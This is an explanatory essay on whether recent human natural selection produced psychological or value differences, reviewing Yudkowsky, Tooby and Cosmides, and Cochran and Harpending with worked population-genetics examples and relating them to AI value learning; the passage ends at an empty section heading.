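# Recent human genetic selection, psychological differences, and the idea of one shared human value system

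## What is the disagreement about?

The psychological unity of humankind is the claim that all humans without serious impairment share the same basic mental machinery, including the same emotions, capacity for language and planning, and kinds of motive. Most anthropologists accept some version of this claim, but it is less clear how much psychological difference it allows. Natural selection continued after people spread out of Africa and after some of them took up farming about 10,000 years ago, and it has since altered skin colour, digestion and resistance to disease. Researchers disagree about whether it also altered minds, and whether any such change is large enough to affect what people value. This matters for artificial intelligence because some safety proposals have a machine learn "human values" from evidence about humans, which assumes that there is a single set of values to learn.

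Two short texts define the dispute. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that complex adaptations (functional systems, such as an eye or an emotion, that need many genes working together) must be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, because evolution cannot build them from rare genes. He concluded that all humans have nearly the same brain design, since the brain consists largely of such systems. He described the remaining variation as a "thin froth" of single genetic differences.

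Kaj Sotala replied in May 2010 with *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*. The forum LessWrong hosts both this essay and Yudkowsky's, and lists them together on its wiki page *Human universal*. Sotala summarised *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), a book by Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned anthropologist, and Henry Harpending, an anthropologist at the University of Utah. Cochran and Harpending claim that minor genetic changes can spread through a population within a few thousand years and have powerful effects. They conclude that populations that lived under different pressures probably ended up with slightly different minds.

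Neither side expects to find a tribe with an extra emotion, and neither thinks selection has ended. Cochran and Harpending concede that 50,000 years is probably too short for a new complex adaptation. Yudkowsky says that genetic variants compete all the time, with one of them winning in "a few hundred generations", or roughly ten thousand years for humans. They disagree about how much these small genetic differences can do. Yudkowsky compared them to slightly smoother feathers on a bird that has wings either way. Cochran and Harpending think that small changes to existing systems can add up to real differences in temperament and ability, including differences in the average between populations. The claim about population averages is the most contested in the dispute, and good evidence that individuals differ does not establish it.

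Some of the disagreement is only about what human differences are being compared with. Z. M. Davis, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, granted that humans are virtually alike compared with the whole range of minds that could exist, but added that the variation among people is still enormous from a human perspective. Both statements can be true. The first is informative to someone who worries that a machine might lack anything resembling compassion, but not to a judge deciding how much compassion a defendant deserves.

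### The older doctrine

Anthropologists had a similar idea long before anyone argued for it from genetics. Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind* (2019) defines the doctrine of psychic unity as the view that all humans share a similar mental makeup and that similarities between cultures are evidence of similar causes. Adolf Bastian (1826–1905) gave the doctrine its anthropological form in Germany, and Franz Boas took it up in the United States and Edward Burnett Tylor in Britain. Anthropologists disagreed about whether those causes were shared biology or the spread of customs between peoples. Some versions added that all cultures pass through the same stages at different speeds. Anthropologists today generally accept psychic unity itself, but their theories no longer rely on it much.

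Evolutionary psychologists put the idea of psychic unity to a new use. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990), in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, asked whether a single human nature was compatible with the fact that every individual is a unique combination of genes. They thought it was, since evolution produces both the psychological universals and the genetic differences. Yudkowsky (2006) still used the older name, "psychic unity", and credited it to evolutionary psychologists. He had also defended human unity on separate grounds. Yudkowsky (2001), in *One humanity, all in the same boat*, a message to a mailing list, wrote that the happiness of an American programmer should weigh no more than that of an Indian programmer. That message makes no genetic argument and doesn't need one, because people can have equal moral worth whether or not their psychologies match.

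### The genetics behind the argument

An *allele* is one of the alternative versions of a stretch of DNA at a given place in the genome. Each person inherits two, one from each parent, which may be the same or different, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*. For example, one allele near the gene for the enzyme that digests milk sugar keeps the body producing that enzyme in adulthood, while another allows production to decline after childhood.

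The *selection coefficient*, written $s$, is the proportional advantage in survival and reproduction that an allele gives its carriers per generation. With $s = 0.02$, carriers leave 102 surviving children for every 100 that other people leave. Nobody would notice this in a village, but it compounds. In the simplest model, where each copy of the allele multiplies its carrier's reproductive success by $1+s$, the ratio of the favoured allele to its rival grows by that same factor every generation. If $p_0$ is the allele's frequency at the start and $p_t$ its frequency after $t$ generations, then

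$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

An allele takes about 460 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 99% when $s = 0.02$, or roughly 13,000 years at 28 years per generation. With $s = 0.05$ it takes fewer than 190 generations, or a little over 5,000 years. Geneticists call such a rise a *selective sweep*.

*Genetic drift* is change in allele frequencies by chance. If only two people in a village of forty carry an allele and neither happens to have children, the village loses it, however useful it was. Drift works mainly in small, isolated populations, and NHGRI notes that it can make a trait overwhelmingly common or remove it altogether. The standard formula for its typical size in one generation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/2N}$, where $p$ is the allele's frequency and $N$ is the number of people breeding. An allele at 50% will typically move by about five percentage points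 in a group of 50 people and half a point in a group of 5,000. A change in frequency alone is therefore not evidence of selection, and researchers have to show that it was larger or steadier than drift would produce.

Most traits that interest psychologists are *polygenic*, meaning that many alleles influence them, most with very small effects. Thousands of alleles affect height, for example, and most add or subtract a few millimetres at most. Selection can raise a population's average height by making many of the height-increasing alleles slightly more common, without any of them going through a full sweep. This makes selection on a polygenic trait much harder to detect than selection on milk digestion.

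To find such alleles, researchers run a *genome-wide association study* (GWAS), which tests very many DNA variants for statistical association with a trait in living people. Suppose one allele makes up 31% of the copies at its place in the genome among people with insomnia, and 30% among people who sleep well. In a large enough sample, a difference that small can be statistically significant. But the association doesn't show that this allele contributes to insomnia, so researchers typically go on to search the neighbouring DNA for the variant that does.

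A *polygenic score* puts the results of a GWAS together for one person. It is a sum of the person's alleles, weighted by their estimated association with the trait:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the person carries of allele $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight that the study gave it. Take three alleles for height with weights of +2, +1 and −1 millimetres. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores +5. Someone with none, one and two copies scores −1. Real scores can add up thousands or even millions of such terms, so small errors in the weights can add up too, especially if they all lean the same way.

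*Population structure*, meaning differences in ancestry within a sample, is one source of bias in these studies. It can make an allele look associated with a trait, or favoured by selection, when it is neither. Geneticists often illustrate this with chopsticks. A careless GWAS of chopstick use in San Francisco would find hundreds of alleles that are more common in people of East Asian ancestry but have nothing to do with handling chopsticks. Studies of selection have a similar problem, because an allele can become common in a region when migrants bring it, even if it gives its carriers no advantage.

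*Heritability*, written $h^2$, is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is statistically due to genetic differences. Researchers have traditionally estimated it from twins. Identical twins have almost no differences in their DNA, while fraternal twins share half of theirs on average, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins are, genes probably explain some of its variation. The simplest estimate doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If these are 0.60 and 0.35, then $h^2 = 2 \times (0.60 - 0.35) = 0.50$.

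Heritability is probably the easiest of these ideas to misread. According to MedlinePlus, a US government health site, a heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences among people account for 70% of the variability in a trait in that population, not that genes cause 70% of the trait. The language a person speaks runs in families but has a heritability of zero. Hair colour has a high heritability, yet anyone can change it with dye. Heritability also depends on who is in the sample. Hair colour varies so little in China that its heritability there would be quite low, as Medical Xpress (2013) explains.

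Medical Xpress gives the example of walking on two legs, which has a heritability close to zero. Humans need genes to walk, but nearly everyone has those genes, and most people who cannot walk have had accidents. So a universal adaptation will have almost no heritability, and a highly heritable trait is one on which people's genes still differ. Heritable differences in anxiety, for example, do not refute the claim that everyone has the same mechanisms for fear.

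### What "values" can mean

Much of the confusion in this dispute arises because people on both sides write about "values" and "minds" as if the words were clear. "Values" can mean *basic motives and emotions*, such as the capacity for pity, jealousy, fear, or attachment to one's children. It can mean the *weight a person gives to each good* when goods compete, such as how far pity should yield to loyalty. Or it can mean the *judgements a person would reach after reflection*, once they knew the relevant facts and had worked through their own inconsistencies.

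A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay used pity to distinguish having a motive from how strongly people feel it. Even if the capacity for pity is a complex adaptation and everyone therefore has it, the reader argued, the amount of pity felt varies dramatically between people and situations, and psychopaths feel none. The reader concluded that psychological unity carries no information at all. That goes too far, since a world where nearly everyone can feel pity is very different from one where hardly anyone can. But the reader seems right that an argument for shared motives does not show that everyone feels them equally strongly.

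Whether people would agree after reflection is a separate question from whether they share motives or weigh them alike. Suppose two sisters both pity farm animals and love the family's cooking, but only one gives up meat. They have the same motives but weigh them differently. If they differ only because one of them has visited a slaughterhouse, the difference may disappear once both know the same facts. If it would survive everything either of them could learn, they also differ in their reflective judgements. Another commenter observed that shared motives can even produce conflict, because if all humans want to promote their own ends, they will want incompatible things.

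Yudkowsky's argument bears most directly on motives, and Cochran and Harpending's on weights, so both could be largely right. Neither settles what people would conclude after reflection, which is the sense that matters for Yudkowsky's own proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further, where those wishes agree. Davis suspected that the 2008 essay was leading up to a more or less objective morality for humans, but Yudkowsky replied that this was not its purpose.

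### From selection to a problem for value learning

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence about them, instead of being given a fixed list. Recent selection would make trouble for it only if all of the following were true:

1. Selection acted on humans recently, within the last 10,000 to 50,000 years.
2. It acted on psychological traits.
3. Its effects differ between people or between populations.
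4. Those differences reach values.
5. Reflection would not remove them.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false. The milk allele is good evidence of recent selection, but it isn't evidence about minds. Connecting selection to minds requires alleles with a known relation to a psychological trait. At present, researchers mostly look for these with GWAS and polygenic scores, whose results population structure can confound.

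If selection changed a trait such as proneness to anxiety in the same direction everywhere, and the same alleles became universal, living people would differ from their ancestors but still resemble one another. A machine that studied them would face no new difficulty. If differences remain, it matters a good deal whether they are between neighbours or between populations. Differences between neighbours would be enough to complicate value learning. Heritability estimates can help explain those differences, but each estimate describes one population in one environment, so it cannot explain a gap between two populations.

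A psychological difference is not necessarily a difference in values. An allele that shifts a person's natural bedtime by half an hour has a psychological effect, but hardly anyone would say it changes that person's values. An allele that made people slightly more fearful might change how much weight they give to safety, but researchers would have to measure that effect. It is harder still to test whether the change would survive reflection, because nobody has observed a person who has finished reflecting. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

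Even if the chain breaks, that wouldn't show that people agree. Which language a person speaks has a heritability of zero, yet humans speak thousands of languages, and values might differ as widely because of upbringing and history alone. A genetic cause also wouldn't make a difference permanent, just as people can dye their hair even though its natural color is genetic. Genetics could only help explain where some of the differences come from, and perhaps how they would respond to a change of circumstances.

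For someone who wants a machine to learn "human values", the answer affects what the machine should do when the people it learns from disagree. If everyone has the same underlying values and differs only through ignorance, error and circumstance, disagreement is noise, and evidence from more people should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Learning from a few thousand people in one country might even be enough. If people differ in the values themselves, pooling their evidence can misrepresent them however much of it there is. For example, if half of a population gives loyalty a weight of 0.8 and fairness a weight of 0.2, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, which matches nobody's values. The designer then needs a rule for combining people's values or choosing among them, and has to defend that rule on ethical and political grounds.

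## Why would all humans be expected to share one mental design?

Nearly everyone has two lungs, a stomach and a pancreas, arranged in the same way, although the stomach's size, shape and acidity vary from person to person. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) saw no reason to think that evolution had shaped minds differently. They expected people to share the same "mental organs", such as systems for vision, jealousy or fear of snakes, but to differ in how easily and how strongly those systems respond.

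Part of the argument applies to any complicated machine. A car runs just as well with a radiator hose of a different colour, and slightly worse with a worn part. But a part of a radically different design will stop the engine unless someone also redesigns the parts around it. Engineers often make such coordinated changes, but random mutation almost never does, so evolution mostly makes small changes to a design that already works.

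This is why designs change gradually, but a species might still contain several designs at once. The rest of the argument is that sexual reproduction makes this unlikely.

### How sexual reproduction breaks up a design

A child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a combination that works well in a parent rarely passes on intact. Suppose a mental system needs six particular alleles, each at a different place in the genome. If a woman has one copy of each and the father of her child has none, the child inherits all six with probability $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64. With 20 alleles, the chance would be about one in a million.

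Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a whole population in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. He imagined six interdependent genes, each at 10% frequency and each independent of the others. The share of people who have the complete set is

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Selection would do almost nothing to improve this. Someone who carries one of the genes has the other five with a probability of only 1 in 100,000. Even if the complete system raised reproductive success by 50%, carrying one of its genes would on average be worth $0.5 \times 0.00001$, or 0.0005%. Drift would swamp an advantage that small in any population with fewer than about 100,000 people breeding.

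Yudkowsky gets one in a million by treating "10% frequency" as the share of people who have the gene. If it instead means the share of all copies at that place in the genome, and one copy is enough, then 19% of people carry each gene and about one person in 21,000 has all six. That is still far too few for selection to favour the six genes as a set.

Evolution avoids the problem by adding genes one at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that improves on A will benefit nearly everyone who inherits it, so B spreads too. A gene C that depends on both may then spread in the same way. By the time a system built this way has dozens of parts, almost everyone in the species has all of them.

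Real systems probably need many more than six genes. Tooby and Cosmides wrote of hundreds or thousands. If a system needed 100 genes and failed if any one was missing, and 99% of people had each gene, only 37% of people would have a working system. For 95% of people to have one, about 99.95% would have to have each gene. Most biological systems lose some performance when a part is missing instead of failing altogether. Still, the more parts a system has, the closer each part has to be to universal.

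Genes that other genes depend on also become hard to replace. Suppose a new version of gene A would raise fitness by 1%, but it disables gene B, which adds 3%. Anyone who inherits the new version is about 2% less fit, so selection removes it. Yudkowsky pointed out that some genes that control human embryonic development have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Almost any change to these genes does harm because so many others depend on them.

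People can share a mental design and still differ genetically in other respects, as they do. Tooby and Cosmides explained much of this variation by disease. Parasites go through vast numbers of generations within one human lifetime and adapt to the proteins most common among their hosts, which gives people with unusual proteins an advantage. On this theory, selection favours variety in the proteins people are built from but uniformity in their design. Tooby and Cosmides compared this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The houses would seem identical to their occupants, but termites that could eat through the wooden one could not damage the others.

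### Why men and women can differ

Yudkowsky allowed one exception to the rule, the difference between the sexes. If a single developmental gene came in two versions that each set off a different complex design, the version that led to more surviving children would ordinarily replace the other long before either design became complex. Neither sex can replace the other, because every child has one mother and one father. If men became rare, the average man would have more children than the average woman, and alleles that led parents to have sons would spread. Both designs can therefore last indefinitely, and Yudkowsky accepted that men and women could have evolved different emotional makeups where selection pushed the sexes in opposite directions. Without such opposition, a change that selection favours in one sex tends to appear in both, which is why men have nipples.

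The sexes are less of an exception to a shared genetic design than they seem. Tooby and Cosmides noted that almost every gene in a woman has been in men in earlier generations, and that almost every gene in a man, apart from those on the Y chromosome, has been in women. A man carries the genes for building a uterus and can pass them to his daughters. If only women carried those genes, and only men carried the genes for male organs, every child would inherit a jumble of the two sets. Instead, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both, and one gene on the Y chromosome determines which ones the embryo uses. Tooby and Cosmides named the wrong gene (geneticists identified the right one, SRY, later in 1990), but the error doesn't affect their argument.

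Some other species don't use a genetic switch. Nest temperature determines an alligator's sex, and diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. In general, a species can contain several complex designs if all its members carry the genes for each design and something simple selects between them. Tooby and Cosmides expected the selector to usually be a cue from the environment, because a cue can match people to their surroundings, for example by making them aggressive in a violent neighbourhood, whereas a gene fixes the choice at conception. But they did not rule out genetic switches for personality, so their version of the argument is less strict than Yudkowsky's.

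### Can a gene spread while its partner is rare?

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky claims that gene A must become nearly universal before there is substantial selection for a gene B that depends on it. A commenter named Tyler replied that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, provided B does no harm to people without A.

The arithmetic supports him. Let $p_A$ be the share of people who have A, $b$ the benefit of B to those people, and $c$ its cost to people without A. The average advantage of B is then

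$$s_B = p_A b - (1-p_A)c$$

With $p_A = 0.2$, $b = 0.05$ and no harm to people without A, $s_B$ is 0.01. B's average benefit is 1% instead of 5%, so it still spreads, but about five times more slowly than if everyone had A. But if B lowers the fitness of people without A by more than 1.25%, its average advantage becomes negative and it dies out.

Yudkowsky overstated this step, but his conclusion about large systems still holds. If B depended on five independent genes, each present in 20% of people, its 5% benefit would shrink to 0.0016% on average. And if A is useful on its own, it will keep spreading along with B until both are nearly universal anyway. People would differ in the meantime, but only in a two-part system.

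If something keeps gene A at 20% permanently, a gene B that helps only people with A and harms no one will spread until almost everyone has it. A gene C that improves on the combination of A and B can then spread in the same way, and so can a gene D. In time, a fifth of the population would have a complex system that the rest lacked, even though the rest carried every gene for it except A. Gene A would then act as a switch, like the one on the Y chromosome. The reshuffling of genes does not prevent this, because all the genes except A are universal. The argument for a single design therefore also needs the premise that a switch like A rarely stays at an intermediate frequency long enough for such a system to evolve.

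### Types that keep each other in balance

An allele can stay at an intermediate frequency through *frequency-dependent selection*, in which its advantage depends on how common it already is. Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of a moth that comes in brown and green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive better and increase until they are the common ones. Birds then learn to look for that colour instead, so neither colour disappears.

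The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that behaviour can work in the same way. In his best-known model, animals compete for something worth $V$. "Doves" share it or give way, and "hawks" fight for it. When two hawks meet, one wins $V$ and the other suffers an injury that costs $C$. Hawks do well among doves and badly among other hawks, so if injury costs more than the prize is worth, the population settles at a share of hawks equal to

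$$p = \frac{V}{C}$$

If winning a prize adds 2 points and an injury takes away 10, the population is stable when a fifth of the animals are hawks, which always fight. But the same balance can arise if every animal has the same psychology and fights in a fifth of its contests. Another stable mixture arises if every animal fights when it is larger than its opponent and gives way when it is smaller, so that half fight and half give way. So even good evidence that a mixture of behaviours is stable would not show that there are inherited types.

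Tooby and Cosmides therefore required a good deal of evidence for any claim that a personality trait is one of several evolved strategies. The traits that make up the strategy must occur together in a combination that makes sense, as when large people are aggressive and small people restrained. The strategy must also become less advantageous as more people adopt it, and a realistic model must predict the proportions that actually exist. They did not count a plausible story as a demonstration, such as the idea that impulsive extraverts need prudent introverts to save them from disaster and the introverts need some pushing. In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides knew of no personality trait that met all these conditions.

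Some animals do have inherited behavioural types. The best-studied case is probably the ruff, a wading bird whose males gather in spring to display to females. Most males have dark collars of feathers and defend a small patch of ground. A minority have pale collars and display alongside the dark-collared males but defend no ground. A very small number look like females and mate by stealth. The difference comes from a *supergene*, a group of neighbouring genes that pass from parent to offspring as a block. Long ago, a stretch of chromosome containing more than a hundred genes broke off and reattached back to front. In a bird with one normal and one reversed copy, the two versions can hardly exchange genes, so the alleles inside the reversed stretch stay together. Birds with two reversed copies die before hatching, so the reversed version cannot become universal.

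The ruff is a serious counterexample to Tooby and Cosmides's claim that different coordinated designs cannot, even in principle, depend on sets of genes that differ between individuals. They argued that recombination breaks up linked genes, especially in long-lived species, and added that nobody had found a supergene of 100 functional genes in humans. In the ruff, a reversed chromosome segment has blocked recombination across about 100 genes. Even so, the three kinds of male, which court differently, have the same wings, senses and migration. Much of the supergene's effect seems to come through hormones, which alter systems that every ruff has rather than building a new kind of brain.

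Humans carry large reversed segments too. One on chromosome 8 is about four million DNA letters long, close to the size of the ruff's, and both orientations are common. Large genetic studies have associated it with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, but the average difference is tiny and its carriers do not form a recognisable type. The closest human equivalent of the ruff's supergene is the Y chromosome, and sex differences are already an exception in the argument for a shared design. An undiscovered supergene for personality isn't impossible, but one that produced distinct types should have been fairly easy to find by now. The ruff's supergene is several million years old. A human one of that age would be older than our species, so it would probably occur on every continent and produce differences between neighbours more than between peoples.

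### Why heritable personality differences persist

Selection tends to make the best allele universal, yet people still differ genetically in personality. Tooby and Cosmides thought most of these differences served no purpose. They attributed some to new mutations and others to side effects of the protein variety that protects people from parasites, since the brain is made of proteins like the rest of the body. They compared the result to giving identical people 10,000 microscopic brain lesions each, in random places, plus a few larger ones. Nobody would lose a mental organ, but their tastes, talents and tempers would differ a little.

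Some heritable differences in behavior may arise even when everyone has the same psychological mechanism. Suppose everyone follows the rule of being aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Large, strong people will fight more often than small, weak ones. Since size and strength are partly genetic, aggressiveness will be heritable even though the rule is identical in everyone. Tooby and Cosmides called this *reactive heritability*. A twin study can therefore find genes "for" aggression that really affect muscle, and the same genes might have no effect on aggression in a society where fighting never brings any benefit.

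Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research*, defended a theory that gives selection a larger role. They had argued that intelligence and personality vary for different reasons, and that differences in intelligence come mainly from *mutation–selection balance*, in which new harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes old ones. If a gene mutates harmfully once in 100,000 copies per generation, and each mutation reduces its carrier's reproductive success by 1%, about 0.1% of the copies of that gene will carry such a mutation. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way, the average person carries about ten of these mutations, and people will differ in how many they have.

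For personality, they thought selection itself preserves the variation. A bold person may do well where strangers are friendly and food is scattered, and a cautious person where strangers are dangerous. If conditions vary enough between places, social roles and generations, no level of boldness is best everywhere, and alleles for both boldness and caution can persist. This is a form of *balancing selection*. The frequency dependence that keeps both colours of moth in existence is another.

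The psychologist Timothy Bates objected in *Out of the Armchair* (2007) that Penke and his co-authors had tried to explain personality from theory instead of empirical study. He thought they overstated the constraints on evolution and underestimated how much researchers could learn directly by comparing genomes. Penke and his colleagues replied by defending the plausibility of the model and the scientific status of evolutionary genetics.

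Later genetic studies have made the simplest versions of balancing selection look unlikely. If a few old genetic variants maintained the differences in personality, GWAS should have found common alleles with large effects, but they have mostly found many alleles with very small effects. This fits mutation and weak selection somewhat better, though it does not rule out balancing selection that acts weakly on thousands of alleles, which would be hard to detect. A heritable tendency to take risks is equally real whether selection preserved it or failed to remove it.

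### What can still differ

The argument from recombination applies to systems that need many genes at once, not to a single allele with a large effect, which a child can inherit intact from one parent. Tooby and Cosmides gave the milk-digestion allele and the sickle-cell allele, which protects against malaria, as examples of such local adaptations. A single allele could in theory affect behaviour in a similar way, if one change to an existing mechanism were enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a variant of DRD4, a dopamine receptor gene, as a possible source of personality types. But larger studies have mostly failed to confirm early reports linking DRD4 to novelty-seeking, and variation in a single gene would in any case belong to the "froth" that Yudkowsky had allowed for.

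People can also lack a system that nearly everyone else has. A complex adaptation may take hundreds of genes to build, but one bad mutation can disable it, and Yudkowsky made an explicit exception for such cases. In phenylketonuria, for instance, a fault in one gene stops the body from breaking down a common component of protein, and without a special diet the build-up causes severe intellectual disability. Selection usually keeps mutations this harmful rare. But if a capacity stopped being useful, selection would no longer protect it, and a population could lose it much faster than it could evolve a replacement.

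People who seem to lack a psychological mechanism may have one that is just harder to trigger. When one person develops a terror of snakes after a single fright and another never does, Tooby and Cosmides thought it more likely that both have the mechanism but that it takes more to set it off in the second person. Similarly, they said that some people may have a "shorter fuse" for genetic reasons while the mechanism behind anger is universal. Pity could vary in the same way.

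Experience also changes what a shared mechanism produces. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that violence in childhood might lower the threshold for aggression, because such violence was once a reliable sign of a violent society. A child from a peaceful family could then have the same evolved psychology as one from a feuding village, yet behave quite differently as an adult. *The Adapted Mind* (1992), which they edited with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, locates human universality mainly in evolved psychological mechanisms rather than in the behaviour of different cultures.

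It is also unclear how much of the mind the argument covers, because it shows that complex adaptations should be nearly universal but not which mental capacities are complex adaptations. Vision surely is one. A sense of fairness might be another, or children might build it from more general abilities and what their parents teach them. In that case everyone would share the abilities, but their genes wouldn't guarantee that they develop the same sense of fairness, or any at all. Yudkowsky could cite Donald Brown's list of human universals as support, but that is evidence from anthropology and doesn't follow from the argument about recombination.

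The argument implies that no human population should have a complex emotion or faculty that the others lack. But recombination puts no comparable limit on how much populations can differ in the strength of these traits. Suppose that alleles at 1,000 places in the genome each make pity slightly stronger, independently of one another, and that each has a frequency of 50%. The average person has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible copies, with a standard deviation of about 22. If selection raised the frequency of each allele to 52%, the average would rise to 1,040. That is 1.8 standard deviations, enough to put about 96% of people above the old average if environment had no effect on the trait. With a heritability of 50%, the shift would still be about 1.3 standard deviations. This change would require no new alleles and would not add or remove any part of a mental system.

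Tooby and Cosmides conceded that the best threshold for anger, or the best average level of arousal, was unlikely to be exactly the same everywhere, and that selection might have moved populations apart in such respects. They expected this to be very slow and to require stable conditions and relative isolation. These claims about history and rates of change could be wrong even if Tooby and Cosmides are entirely right about recombination.

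## Is ten thousand years long enough for selection to change behaviour?

Tooby and Cosmides expected selection to move populations apart only very slowly. How slowly depends on the strength of selection, and when $s$ is small the arithmetic is easy. An allele's *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, rise by about $s$ in every generation:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \approx \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + st$$

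Ten thousand years is about 357 generations at 28 years each. An allele that starts at a frequency of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. If its advantage is 0.86% per generation, selection adds 357 × 0.0086, or 3.07, to the log-odds over that time. This raises the log-odds to 0.87 and the frequency to about 70%. If its advantage is 0.1%, selection adds only 0.36 and the allele ends up at about 14%.

A reproductive advantage of about 1% can turn a minority of carriers into a majority in ten thousand years, even though carriers would have only one extra surviving child for every 116 that other people had. An advantage of 0.1% would barely change an allele's frequency. In a population of 10,000 breeding people, drift alone would typically move an allele at 10% up or down by about four percentage points in the same time, so nobody could tell from this one allele whether selection had acted.

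A new mutation has much further to spread because it starts as a single copy. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, the anthropologist John Hawks gives its chance of spreading as about $2s$, where $s$ is its selective advantage, so nine in ten mutations with a 5% advantage are lost. In a population of a million people, a mutation that arose 5,000 years ago would need an advantage of roughly 8% to have reached 50% by now. So any large change in behaviour within the last few thousand years would probably have come from alleles that were already fairly common.

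### Traits that depend on many alleles

Most psychological differences involve thousands of alleles, but it is possible to predict how such a trait will respond to selection without following each one. Animal breeders use the *breeder's equation*:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by each parent's number of surviving children, and the average of their whole generation. $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The equation includes heritability because children inherit only the genetic part of what made their parents unusual.

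Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* reports Cochran and Harpending's conjecture that farming societies may have bred people to be less aggressive, partly because rulers quickly eliminated lawbreakers and rebels. Suppose a state kills the most aggressive 1% of each generation before they have children. The survivors are on average 0.027 standard deviations less aggressive than the whole generation. With a heritability of 40%, the next generation's average falls by 0.4 × 0.027, or about 0.011 standard deviations. That is far too little to notice, but after 100 generations, or 2,800 years, it would add up to more than one standard deviation.

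The example assumes that the state always finds the right people, and finds them early, for 100 generations. It also assumes that aggression brings no advantages. The book claims that 16 million men in central Asia descend from Genghis Khan, and a commenter under Sotala's essay objected that selection must have worked against submissiveness among rulers. If aggressive people who escaped punishment had enough extra children to raise the parents' average by 0.027 standard deviations, the effect would disappear. The breeder's equation shows that weak selection can change a trait a great deal if it keeps its direction, but historical evidence is needed to show whether this happened to any human temperament.

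A commenter on Sotala's essay, apparently Harpending, added that in the standard theory the number of genes affecting a trait makes no difference to how fast it evolves. On that view, IQ could change as fast as skin colour if selection were equally strong and the two traits equally heritable. The commenter allowed that interactions between genes might complicate this in practice.

### The case in *The 10,000 Year Explosion*

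Cochran and Harpending concede that new complex adaptations need more than ten thousand years, so their case rests on small changes to existing systems. They add that an adaptation that is a burden to maintain can disappear quickly once it is useless. They say cave fish, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years.

They offer two reasons for thinking that useful small changes became more common. The first is population growth, by their figures from about 250,000 modern humans 60,000 years ago to 60 million 3,000 years ago. With 240 times as many people, a mutation that used to occur once in 100,000 years would occur about every 400 years. (Sotala's summary gives 10,000 years instead of 100,000, which doesn't fit the population figures.) The second is that farming changed which alleles were useful by bringing new foods, new diseases, crowded settlements and rulers. Cochran gave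 both reasons to Scientific American, which reported his view that human evolution has been far faster over the past few thousand years than over the past few million.

Population growth probably matters less for the evolution of minds than of bodies. Hawks explains that a large population evolves faster only when adaptation depends on a rare mutation, and gives the example of flies exposed to pesticide. In a small laboratory population, flies usually become resistant through slight changes in many genes. When farmers spray a large area, a single mutation that gives complete resistance sometimes appears, although only about one fly in a billion has it. Human temperament looks much more like the laboratory case, because people already differ in thousands of alleles that affect it. Selection would therefore have had plenty of variation to act on even in a small population. This makes farming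 a stronger argument than population growth for changes in behaviour, provided that farming consistently favoured some temperaments.

### The tame foxes

Cochran and Harpending support their case with animals whose behaviour people have changed. The best-known example is an experiment on silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in the 1950s. He started with 30 males and 100 females (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*) and bred from the foxes that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. In the usual telling, ten generations of this breeding turned wild foxes into animals that craved human attention. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails or patches of white fur. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness had also caused these physical changes, and many biologists took this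 as proof of a *domestication syndrome*, a set of traits that tend to appear together in domesticated species.

Lord and colleagues objected that Belyaev's foxes were never wild. They came from Soviet fur farms, whose animals descended from foxes that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept since the 1880s. Those breeders selected mainly for fur, but experts at the time associated docility with fertility, and a 1922 photograph shows a fur farmer holding an apparently calm fox. Several of the supposed effects of Belyaev's selection, including white patches, had already appeared in the Canadian foxes.

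The bodily changes were also rarer than one would expect from their fame. Lord and colleagues report curled tails in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and loss of pigment in 12% and 1%. Ears were slow to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17%, nearly the same rate. Both populations descended from few animals, so drift could have produced even large differences between them.

Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, disputed this argument, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. But she acknowledged that some of the farm foxes, under 10%, had not been very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive.

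Lord and colleagues still accept the result that Cochran and Harpending need most, which is that the selected foxes differ genetically in their social development. They attribute the speed of the change to alleles that the population already had. Fast selection on human temperament would presumably also act on existing alleles. The fox experiment gives much weaker support to the idea that selecting for one behaviour brings a set of other changes with it.

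### What a dog's breed predicts

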